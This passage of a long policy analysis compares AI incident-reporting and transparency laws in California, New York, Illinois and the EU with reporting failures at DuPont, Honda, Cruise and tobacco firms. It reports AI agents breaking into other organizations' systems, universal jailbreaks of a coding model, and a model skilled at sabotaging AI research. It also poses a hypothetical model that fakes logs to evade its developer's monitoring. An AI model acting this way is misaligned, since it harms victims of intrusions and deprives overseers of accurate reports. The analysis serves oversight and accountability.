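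The most useful finding for an enforcer may be about xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu counts 44 material changes in the latest one, completed in June 2026, and 24 of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If the revised document is xAI's framework under SB 53, the company had to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu does not accuse xAI of a violation, and the statute doesn't define a material change. Still, an official could use public documents alone to question whether xAI complied.

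Zhu wants the law to require companies to list every material change and its direction, because a company can justify changing its framework without saying what it changed. Anthropic has come close by publishing marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. The EU's AI Office could compare versions itself, since companies that signed the Code of Practice must send it every update within five business days. In California, members of the public would have to save the old versions themselves, and do it quickly, because companies sometimes replace files without notice in the label or address. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had put altered text under the same version label or web address, and two of them involved material changes.

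### Checks by invitation

Outsiders can compare documents to see what a company promised, but checking whether it kept the promise usually requires access to its models, logs or staff. So far, outsiders have mostly needed the company's invitation to get that access.

OpenAI invited several organizations to test GPT-5.3-Codex. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around a model's safeguards. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely acted deceptively but was better at sabotaging AI research than any model Apollo had tested before. OpenAI published these results, including the unfavorable ones, which suggests that it did not want only flattering tests.

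But OpenAI also decided what the results meant. Testers in a separate exercise found six more universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI judged that these were no reason to delay the release. It relied on an internal report about its safeguards, and the public saw only a summary. The decision may have been sensible, since the model had other layers of protection, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of how well those layers work together.

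The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face breach went deeper, but OpenAI's terms barred any judgment of its safeguards. That excluded the question of whether the company had followed its own framework, which matters most under SB 53. Calvin told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but that they said almost nothing about "OpenAI's organizational failures".

METR and Redwood had a reason to accept those terms, because doing so let them see thousands of transcripts that would otherwise have stayed inside OpenAI. Members of Congress had demanded key records from the company and received little by September, according to Mission Local. The public is better informed because of the researchers' access, but readers may mistake an investigation of the agents for an investigation of OpenAI.

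### What an audit law could add

Illinois's audit law will make outside checks compulsory every year from 2028. California has considered a state register of auditors, in Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, and a state commission on standards, in SB 813. How much outsiders learn from any of these measures will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who receives the findings.

An auditor hired by the developer, as under SB 1047, has a reason to be lenient. A register of auditors can exclude people who are unqualified or have a record of poor work, but the incentive remains if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A state office could avoid this problem by assigning auditors, the way a court appoints a special master.

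Illinois's auditors will see the unredacted framework, which is useful but is only a longer version of the company's own document. To settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor would need the drafts and messages from when OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence, the autonomy test results, and the experts' reasons for their judgment. If the drafts never mentioned long-range autonomy, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker. Unlike a plaintiff with discovery powers, an auditor can get these records only if the law or the contract grants access.

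Outsiders learn nothing from an audit that only the company reads, though it may improve the company's practices. A high-level summary for the Attorney General, as in the July 2025 version of SB 53, would at least come from an independent auditor who had seen the evidence, but the Attorney General could not check the auditor's work. A published report, which the FRONTIER Act would require, would give outsiders more information, even with redactions.

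Even a well-designed audit can find problems too late. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A single annual audit could cover all four, but it might find a missing safeguard months after the model that needed it had gone on sale. Auditors would also have to read old versions of the framework because, as Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current text will treat every unannounced weakening as the normal standard.

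A compliance audit also can't make a weak framework strong. If a framework says that a company "may consider" pausing, an auditor can truthfully certify that the company complied even if it never paused. Common standards would help if someone other than the developers wrote them, and SB 813's commission could write them in California. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Its standards might well be more precise than today's frameworks, since the companies understand the technology best, but the companies would be writing the rules they are audited against.

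## Do companies report against themselves? The record in other industries

Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, officials in the three states will depend mostly on AI developers to report their own failures. Regulators in other industries have depended on companies in the same way for decades. The law required a chemical maker, a carmaker and a robotaxi company to report dangers in their own products, but all three left out important facts. Factory owners and pilots have been more forthcoming, under rules that AI legislators could partly copy.

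### When silence is cheaper

A developer that cares only about money will report an incident if reporting costs less than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose the developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and expects a 50% chance that regulators would find out. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so hiding the incident has an expected cost of $500,000, or about 13 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million, which makes the expected cost $300 million. Actual fines may fall well below these maximums, but the gap between the two is so wide that this hardly affects the comparison.

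The fine may not be the largest cost, though. News of a serious incident could lose the developer customers, bring lawsuits and delay its next model. A developer that reports publicly pays these costs for certain. One that stays silent pays them only if the facts come out, but then it pays the fine as well. Let C be the cost of the facts becoming public, F the fine, and p the chance of getting caught. Reporting costs C and silence costs p × (C + F), so reporting is cheaper only when

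p > C / (C + F)

If C is $100 million, California's fine makes reporting cheaper only when the developer thinks the chance of being found out is above 99%. With the EU's fine, that threshold is about 14%. A cover-up can also anger customers and juries more than the original mistake did. If hiding the incident would add another $50 million in lost business and damages, California's threshold drops to about 66%, so reputation and liability can matter far more than the $1 million fine.

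Incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from public-records requests, so filing one need not make the incident public any sooner. The developer then only has to weigh the cost of filing against the expected fine of $500,000. A few days of lawyers' time would cost less than that, but a leak or an investigation prompted by the report could cost much more.

All this assumes that the company knows what happened. Not looking can be even cheaper, because a developer that never searches its logs faces no fine. It risks much higher costs if the danger grows, but the managers who chose not to look may have left by then.

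### DuPont and the Teflon chemical

DuPont emitted PFOA, a toxic chemical used in making Teflon, for six decades. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines why lawsuits, regulation and the company's reputation failed to stop it. According to an earlier summary with the same title (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), the analysis used DuPont's internal documents to estimate whether polluting was profitable. It found that even managers who could have foreseen every later legal bill would have chosen to pollute if they put the chance of getting caught below 19%. The estimate is about polluting rather than failing to report, but DuPont was less likely to get caught while regulators lacked its data.

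Federal law required DuPont to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk to health or the environment. In 1981 the company learned that PFOA was in the blood of female workers at its West Virginia plant and had crossed the placenta. FloorDaily's *DuPont and EPA at Odds over Teflon Chemistry* describes a one-page document from the period that recorded a confirmed nostril and eye defect in a four-month-old child and an unconfirmed eye and tear duct defect in a two-year-old. Two cases can't prove that PFOA causes birth defects, but the law required DuPont to report evidence of a substantial risk even without proof of harm.

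The EPA learned of this evidence from DuPont's opponents. The Tennant family sued the company in 1999, and by mid-2003 their lawyers had obtained nearly a million pages of its internal files. DuPont also gave its data on PFOA in local drinking water to an attorney for residents in a class action. According to FloorDaily's *EPA Says DuPont Violated Reporting Rules*, the attorney passed the data to the EPA in 2001. The Environmental Working Group (EWG), an advocacy organization, spotted the one-page document in court papers and wrote to the EPA about it in April 2003. The agency then wrote to DuPont asking for an explanation. Its letter, *TSCA 8(e) Reporting Requirements for PFOA Information*, enclosed a copy of the document, which DuPont had marked "Personal and Confidential".

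In July 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of repeatedly failing to report risk information between June 1981 and March 2001 (EPA 2004). That summer a DuPont study measured PFOA in the blood of 12 people who lived near the plant. EWG's *Third TSCA 8(e) Petition* says that the EPA received the study from the residents' law firm on September 15, and that EWG could find no submission by DuPont. If DuPont made none, it did not report the results even while facing a formal complaint about withheld data.

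DuPont settled in December 2005. According to EPA (2005), it agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, then the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts concerned unreported risk information, some of it as recent as 2004. Four of the eight rested on information the EPA obtained only after starting the case. DuPont did not admit liability, as the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* noted, and its general counsel maintained that it had followed the law.

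The residents' lawsuit cost DuPont far more than the penalty did. The company agreed in September 2004 to pay at least $108 million to settle it, according to ENN's *DuPont Rebuts Charges it Failed to Notify Regulators about Chemical Spills*. The Center for Public Integrity reports that after the penalty, DuPont paid another $3.3 million to settle EPA claims that it had again failed to report possible health risks from its chemicals.

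Meredith Miller, an EPA lawyer, conceded that the agency's "fuzzy" guidance in the mid-1990s about what companies had to report was "a big gift to the industry", and said DuPont was using it to defend itself.

The EPA's review of PFOA "might have been more expeditious" if DuPont had submitted the placenta data in 1981, according to the agency's complaint, quoted in EWG's *EPA Finds DuPont Guilty of Withholding Teflon Blood and Water Pollution Studies*. Under a 2002 order, DuPont had to provide clean water to people living near the plant only where PFOA exceeded 150 parts per billion. By 2006 the threshold was 0.5 parts per billion, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*. The agency attributes the change mainly to advances in health research, so nobody can say how much sooner the threshold would have fallen if DuPont had reported the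 data in 1981.

### Honda's missing deaths and injuries

Honda seems to have underreported deaths and injuries more out of neglect than calculation. Since 2003, a federal law called the TREAD Act has required carmakers to send quarterly reports on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which checks them for signs of defects. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) announced that Honda had failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014.

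Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) attributes 431 missed incidents to faults in the company's databases. The system picked up an incident only if staff had entered the date of a written claim, and they often left that field blank when a customer had telephoned first and written later. Other incidents carried codes that the system couldn't match to the government's list of car parts.

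The remaining 1,298, three-quarters of the total, came from Honda's narrow reading of the rule. Carmakers had to report when they received a "notice" that a defect might have killed or injured someone. Honda decided that a police report obtained by its own investigator did not count, because the company had not "received" it. NHTSA disagreed, and Honda later accepted that its reading was wrong.

Ashley Parham died in 2009 after an airbag inflator ruptured in her Honda. Honda included her case in a list of ruptured inflators that it gave NHTSA that September, but omitted it from its quarterly report because the date field was blank. This supports the company's claim that some of its omissions were accidental, since a company trying to hide her death would be unlikely to describe it to NHTSA in another document. But an error that makes a company look safer can last a long time because few employees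 have a reason to investigate it. A Honda employee noticed in 2011 that the date field might be distorting the reports, and apparently nobody followed up.

NHTSA also missed a chance to catch the underreporting. In December 2011 Honda sent it an updated list of deaths and injuries from ruptured airbags made by Takata, a supplier. In January agency staff noticed that some of them were missing from Honda's quarterly reports and telephoned the company, which agreed to investigate. By Honda's account, neither side then followed up. The issue resurfaced only in autumn 2014, when Honda commissioned an outside audit and the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, publicly accused the company of underreporting, according to WVPE's *Honda Fined $70 Million for Underreporting Deaths and Injuries*. That November NHTSA ordered Honda to answer detailed questions and hand over documents within three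 weeks.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Honda imposed two penalties of $35 million, one for unreported deaths and injuries and the other for unreported warranty claims. The first was about $20,000 per unreported incident. Each penalty was the most that Congress allowed for a series of violations. The Department of Transportation was asking Congress to raise that limit to $300 million.

The order's other terms may have mattered more than the money. Honda had to file the missing reports, complete two outside audits, and make both audits public without claiming that any part was privileged or confidential.

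### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It had not detected her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

NHTSA required Cruise to report the crash within a day and to update the report on the tenth day. The form's instructions, quoted in NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, called for a description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the dragging out of both reports and first described it in an updated report on November 3.

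The agency already had a full video of the crash, which Cruise gave it on October 3, before filing the first report. In a videoconference that morning, employees had tried to play the video, but the part with the dragging failed to play and they did not describe it aloud, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. It is hard to see what Cruise hoped to gain by omitting the dragging when the video showed it. Cruise nonetheless accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

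Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) mentions another $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and a reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the injured woman. The company lost more in other ways. *Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty after failing to fully report crash* (Chapman, 2024) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's license, and that Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. These losses followed from the crash as well as the reports, but they show how much more a regulator can do when a company needs its permission to operate, which AI developers do not need from Cal OES.

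NHTSA's form also made the omission easy to prove. It specifically required post-crash details, so Cruise could not argue that the dragging was outside the report's scope. California's "short and plain statement" requirement is much less specific. If an AI developer left out the worst part of an incident, an official would have to show that the omission made the rest of the statement misleading, probably without evidence like Cruise's video.

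### The cigarette makers' ingredient lists

Tobacco companies also had a reporting duty while they were winning in court. A 1984 law required them to give the federal health department a yearly list of the ingredients they added to cigarettes. They did not have to disclose which company or brand used an ingredient, or how much of it, and officials had to keep the list confidential.

The companies could comply fully without revealing anything that would have helped a smoker. Much of the danger comes from burning tobacco, which releases carcinogens even without additives. The law did not cover the companies' own research on smoke, such as Rodgman's reports. The department could study the list and report its concerns to Congress, but it could not order a company to remove an additive. The major companies published a combined list in 1994 because of political pressure; the law did not require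 it. Massachusetts tried to get ingredient lists for each brand, but lost in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*.

A company may report honestly and still expose nothing if legislators ask for the wrong facts and give the recipient no power to use them. SB 53 requires more relevant information, because it covers risk assessments and incidents. But like the health department, Cal OES receives confidential documents and has little authority to act on them.

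### Factories that published their pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known case of disclosure that seems to have changed companies' behavior. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Two years later Congress required American factories above a certain size to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The EPA publishes the figures for each plant, so anyone can look up a nearby factory or rank the worst polluters in a state. As the first reports came due, Monsanto publicly promised deep cuts in its toxic air emissions.

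Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half in about a decade. Publicity probably caused some of the decline, but other pollution rules tightened over the same years. Some of the decline may also not have been real, because the law lets factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a new method of calculation can lower the reported figure without any change at the plant. The EPA's air monitors did not always record drops as large as the ones companies reported.

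Those monitors are still a strength of the system, because a factory that invents its figures has to consider that somebody may measure the air outside its fence. The trigger, handling more than a set quantity of a named chemical, is also clear. And members of the public can sue a factory that fails to file, whereas only the attorneys general can seek penalties under the state AI laws.

The inventory's weakness is that factories report only listed chemicals. PFOA was not listed until 2020, long after DuPont had found it in its workers' blood. A list works well for dangers that regulators already understand, but AI legislators are mostly worried about dangers that are not yet understood.

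### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

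The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a confidential system for reporting errors and near misses. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can file reports, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons with the industry. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days will normally escape a fine or suspension. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

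The arrangement reverses the usual incentive to stay silent. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar. If she says nothing, she risks punishment, while filing a report takes half an hour and protects her. The system therefore receives many reports of events that hurt nobody, which the state AI laws mostly don't require developers to report. Nobody can tell from the reports how common an error is, because filing is voluntary and some people never file.

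Pilots are individuals, but the AI laws place the duty on companies. The FAA's program for airlines is a closer parallel. The agency usually forgoes a penalty if an airline reports its own violation before the agency finds out, and then fixes the cause. This can go wrong if the regulator becomes too friendly with the airline. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks in dozens of planes. It then kept flying them with an FAA supervisor's approval. Two FAA inspectors told Congress about it.

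### Which conditions the AI laws meet

DuPont, Honda and Cruise are not a fair sample, because the news seldom covers companies that report properly and can't cover what others successfully hide. But a broader analysis of 18 transparency policies by Fung and colleagues, cited by Shen and colleagues, found that public disclosures were often ineffective or even counterproductive because of poor information and loopholes.

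Four conditions seem to separate the systems that worked from the ones that didn't. The AI laws meet them unevenly:

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second source of facts | Victims, employees, the public | Victims, the public | Victims, employees, the public; auditors from 2028 | Document requests, tests of the model |
| Clear trigger | For injuries, but not for deception | For injuries, but not for deception | For injuries, but not for deception | Partly, since "serious" is open to argument |
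| Maximum fine at $20 billion in revenue | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $600 million |
| Protection for employees who speak up | Strong, but mainly for safety staff | None in the act | Retaliation banned, with no remedy in the act | Confidential channel to the AI Office |

The second source probably matters most. The residents' lawyers had DuPont's files, and NHTSA had both Honda's separate list of Takata airbags and Cruise's video. Without these, each company's report might have gone unchallenged. An AI agent that breaks into another organization creates a second source, because the victim has its own records, as Hugging Face did. But a model that deceives its developer during internal work leaves evidence only inside the company. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with training data, where a false disclosure may come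 to light only if a worker or supplier who knows the truth complains.

To get companies to report reliably, a law needs both large fines and a way to detect violations. Of the four, only the EU combines a serious penalty with a way for officials to investigate for themselves, though its AI Office has few staff to do so.

The easiest condition to improve would be the clarity of the reporting triggers. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is at least as vague as the EPA guidance that DuPont used as an excuse for not reporting, and Honda's reading of "received" shows how much a company can leave out by interpreting one word narrowly. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to publish examples of what New York developers must report. It could also require answers to specific questions, such as whether the model altered any logs and when staff first saw similar behavior. Cruise's omission was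 easy to prove because NHTSA's form required that level of detail.

The AI laws have adopted only some of the protections that work in aviation. California shields safety employees from retaliation, but SB 53 contains no safe harbors for outside evaluators, which Bommasani and colleagues also recommended. The state laws don't promise leniency to the developer itself either. A developer that promptly reports an incident may reveal that it broke its own framework, which gives the Attorney General evidence for a case against it. A legislature could waive the penalty for violations that a developer reports before anyone else discovers them, and sharply raise it for those the developer conceals. Given what happened at Southwest, it would also want someone other than the office receiving the reports to check that the developer had fixed the problem.

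## Who may read the reports?

An outside office can check a developer's repairs only if it sees the report. In California, New York, Illinois and the EU, the report first goes to officials who keep it confidential. The rules on what they may do with it next vary considerably.

Suppose in April 2027 a developer discovers that one of its models, while working for the company's own engineers, broke into a software supplier's network and faked its activity logs to evade the company's monitoring. Nobody is hurt. The company concedes that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, so it reports the incident to all three states. Because the model is on sale in Europe and the company has signed the Code of Practice, it also reports the breach to the AI Office. A few weeks later, in its quarterly summary on internal use, it tells the states that the model is getting better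 at evading the company's monitoring.

### Where the two documents can go

In California, both documents go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that runs the reporting portal, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows but doesn't require Cal OES or the Attorney General to send the incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before sharing it, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. The list of recipients doesn't include other states, foreign governments or the hacked supplier.

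Internal-use summaries are the documents most likely to contain an early warning, but California has made them the hardest to share. Its sharing clause covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but doesn't mention these summaries, and the most natural reading of the need-to-know limit on access confines them to Cal OES's own staff.

New York allows more sharing with other governments. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, explains that DIGIT may send both documents to "other governmental entities" after weighing factors such as the incident's severity and any continuing risk. It must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. The phrase "other governmental entities" has no geographical limit, so it could plausibly cover Cal OES, a federal agency or the UK's AI Security Institute.

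Illinois sends incident reports to both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General, who enforces the law and so doesn't have to wait for another office to share them. Internal-use summaries seem harder to share. Arnold and Llerena find it "confusing" that some state laws restrict the sharing of this information, which they say is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They don't specify exactly which readers the Illinois act excludes.

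In the EU, the incident report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 78 of the AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and public security when handling what companies send. The article still allows officials to exchange information and issue warnings. Arnold and Llerena point out that under Article 78(5), the Commission and member states can also share confidential material with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. The EU has no direct equivalent of the internal-use summary, but the closest document is the Model Report, which the AI Office receives before a model's release.

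In the table below, "both" means the incident report and the internal-use summary. Anyone outside the offices that receive a document directly can read it only if an official decides to share it.

| Possible reader | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Cal OES: both | DIGIT: both | Emergency management agency: both | AI Office: incident report |
| State Attorney General | Incident report | Both | Incident report, directly | – |
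| Governor and legislature | Incident report | Probably both | Unclear | – |
| Other states (in the EU, member states) | Not listed | Probably both | Unclear | Incident report, where appropriate |
| US federal agencies | Incident report | Probably both | Unclear | Only under a confidentiality agreement |
| Allied governments | Not listed | Probably both | Unclear | Only under a confidentiality agreement |
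| Researchers and the public | Neither | Neither | Unclear | Neither |

New York may let some academics read incident reports that the public can't see. In November the governor launched a center at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, to evaluate advanced AI and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers must publish those frameworks anyway, but if the center counts as a governmental entity, DIGIT could also show it incident reports.

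### What the exemptions do

California and New York exempt both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so journalists and other members of the public can't use those laws to obtain them. In California, the exemption alone probably wouldn't stop Cal OES from publishing a report on its own initiative, but the list of permitted recipients suggests that legislators didn't expect Cal OES to do so.

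New York's exemption also covers copies that DIGIT sends to other governmental entities. This protects copies held by agencies in New York, but New York can't change another state's public-records law. Before sending a report to Texas, for example, DIGIT would want to know that Texas could legally keep it confidential.

### The annual summaries

The public will learn about the incident reports mainly through annual summaries. California's first is due by January 1, 2027. Cal OES must give the Legislature and the Governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

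California's tracker, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no summary on file in August 2026, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed none. The deadline was still far off, so this is unsurprising. More surprisingly, no office appears to have announced how many reports it has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how to file a report but gives no count. New York and Illinois have no reports to count until their laws take effect.

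California's first summary could be almost empty, since Cal OES decided that even the Hugging Face breach didn't require a report. If the total is zero, legislators would still learn that nothing met the definition of a reportable incident in a year when several leading developers admitted that their models had got into other organizations' systems.

Aggregation works much better for thousands of reports, as with car crashes, than for one or two. There are so few large frontier developers that almost any detail about an AI incident could identify the company, so Cal OES might end up publishing little more than the number of reports.

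The annual summary won't cover everything Cal OES receives. The statute doesn't require it to cover risks from internal use. A complaint from a hacked supplier would also be left out if nobody at Cal OES had chosen to review it.

New York's summaries go to the governor and eight legislative leaders and committee members. They begin on January 1, 2028, so legislators might not read about an incident from early 2027 until a year later. DIGIT can add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe in general terms what it had learned from the internal-use summaries. It can also recommend changes to the law.

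### Why keep them secret?

A detailed incident report might describe how a model escaped a sealed test environment, which would help hackers if other companies had the same weakness. Rivals and foreign governments could learn from an internal-use summary what an unreleased model can do. Confidentiality also makes the laws easier to defend in court, because a company has a weaker claim that the state destroyed its trade secrets if only a few officials can read them.

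Supporters of secrecy also argue that companies will be more candid if their reports are confidential. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules, and they observe that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A developer may also write more freely if its customers won't read the report. But unlike a pilot's report to NASA, a developer's report can reach an official who can seek penalties, so confidentiality protects the company's reputation more than its legal position.

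The security argument for keeping reports confidential is strong for the first few weeks after an incident and then weakens. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach 37 days after it realized its agents were responsible. OpenAI chose what to include, but the report suggests that a developer can disclose a lot about a serious incident fairly soon.

### What secrecy costs

Public scrutiny greatly improved outsiders' understanding of the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena credit academics, skeptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, who analyzed the facts in blog posts and tweets and asked questions that officials might not have thought of. None of these people could have helped if the only account had been a few sentences in a Cal OES database.

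Secrecy can also hide a failure that several companies share. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during testing, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear when Google found out. If it had known in May and a government office had warned other developers, OpenAI might have taken its own alerts in June more seriously.

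The three states use the same definition of an incident, so a developer that operates in all of them should report an incident to each one. This weakens the concern that each state will see only part of the pattern, at least for incident reports. Sharing information would help more with complaints from the public, which may reach only one state, and with differences of interpretation. If Cal OES decided that an incident fell below the threshold and DIGIT decided that it didn't, each office should know about the other's decision.

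Possible victims are the worst served. In the example, the supplier's other customers might be running the same vulnerable software, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to warn them. The center that runs California's portal may be able to warn them under a separate statute, also on Counsel Stack, which directs it to share cyber threat information from private companies with the federal Department of Homeland Security and to warn government agencies and "nongovernmental partners" of cyberattacks. If the developer's report counts as threat information, the center could probably pass on the technical details without naming the developer. It is unclear how far SB 53's confidentiality rules limit this older duty, and Cal OES would do well to settle that before an emergency.

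### Ways to share more

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York is a natural place to start because DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services and has broad discretion to share both documents. The plan's main appeal is that no legislature has to act first. It could give officials in the many states without a frontier AI law their first access to what developers report.

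California may be unable to share as much information as it receives, since its statute doesn't list other states as recipients. Sharing reports more widely also creates more places where they could leak. The public still wouldn't see any of them, so the plan could help regulators compare information but wouldn't let outsiders check the regulators or the companies.

Arnold and Llerena would share reports more widely. They want governors and legislatures to see them, to help them write better laws. They want federal agencies to see information relevant to national security, because states often lack the expertise and political legitimacy to handle it. They also favor exchanging information with the EU and the UK's AI Security Institute, and would let governments inform vulnerable companies and the public where appropriate.

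One proposal is that laws could let companies anonymize and aggregate their own reports, so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. Companies could then share reports more safely, but the reports would be harder to check, because an official who doesn't know which company had the incident can't ask it for the logs. It would be better for the company to identify itself to the receiving office, and for the office to remove the name before sharing the report.

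California's November recommendations would require licensed outside auditors to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. After any emergency shutdown, Cal OES would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Developers could learn from that guidance even if the findings stayed confidential.

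Delayed publication would benefit the public most. A state could release each incident report after, for example, 90 days, to give the developer and its victims time to fix the weakness, and extend the delay if a danger remained. An official, rather than the developer, would decide what to redact and explain each redaction. This would address most of the security argument, but not the argument about candor. A company that knew its report would become public in three months might write less, or decide that the incident didn't qualify. Delayed publication therefore needs a clear rule for which incidents must be reported and a form with specific questions, or the published reports may be evasive.

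Even that collection would be far less useful than the tobacco archive. Anyone can search the cigarette makers' papers for a name or a phrase, and a memo in one company's files can explain what another company did, as British American Tobacco's memo did for the closure of Reynolds's laboratory. Researchers can also return to the archive with questions that nobody had when the papers came out. An annual summary gives readers only the totals that an official chose to calculate. Readers could use the full reports to compare companies and spot repeated failures, but the reports would still be short statements that each developer wrote for a regulator. The memos, test logs and arguments behind those statements would stay inside the company unless somebody had the power to demand them.

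## Can disclosure lead to subpoenas and lawsuits?

California's Attorney General can issue an investigative subpoena, which orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions before anyone has filed a lawsuit. This suggests another defense of disclosure laws. Even if a company's report doesn't expose the company by itself, it can be useful if it gives an official a reason to demand the documents behind it.

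### From a public claim to a subpoena

Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff monitor every agent during testing, and the developer later admits that an agent spent a week on the internet before anyone noticed. An official who compares the two statements can subpoena the monitoring logs and the messages of the staff on duty. If nobody was watching, the promise was false, and the official can sue over it, which opens discovery.

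In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate on mere suspicion, or because it wants assurance that a company is obeying the law. The value of disclosure is therefore mostly practical, because an office with limited staff can use it to decide which company to look at and what to ask for. An official who has read a developer's framework and incident report already knows the names of some tests and the dates of some failures. Minnesota's lawyers, by contrast, spent sixteen months fighting for indexes to the tobacco companies' files.

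Publishing a false safety claim can also break the law even if nobody is hurt, whereas tobacco plaintiffs needed an injured victim. The claim affects what evidence a plaintiff may request, too. If a company has claimed that its model can't help make a bioweapon, its tests of that ability are the main evidence.

The process is most likely to fail at the first step, when an official has to notice that a claim may be false. The Midas Project's February complaint about OpenAI relied on published documents, and the Attorney General's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating. The office's first publicly announced investigation of OpenAI's agents followed the highly visible Hugging Face breach.

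### Bonta's investigation

Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened that investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Bonta had unusual leverage over OpenAI because the company had signed a binding agreement when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety. An official investigating another developer might have no such agreement.

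Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena covered the Hugging Face breach and other cybersecurity incidents. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information.

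About seven weeks later, on November 16, Bonta sued. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accused OpenAI of thwarting his investigation. He said it had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. If that is accurate, the state had almost none of OpenAI's internal documents when it sued.

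A thin response after seven weeks doesn't prove obstruction, because a large company can need months to search its files. Bonta could also have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, and he doesn't appear to have done so before he sued. But the lawsuit gives him broader tools, and he no longer has to rely on OpenAI's cooperation.

### What the state alleges

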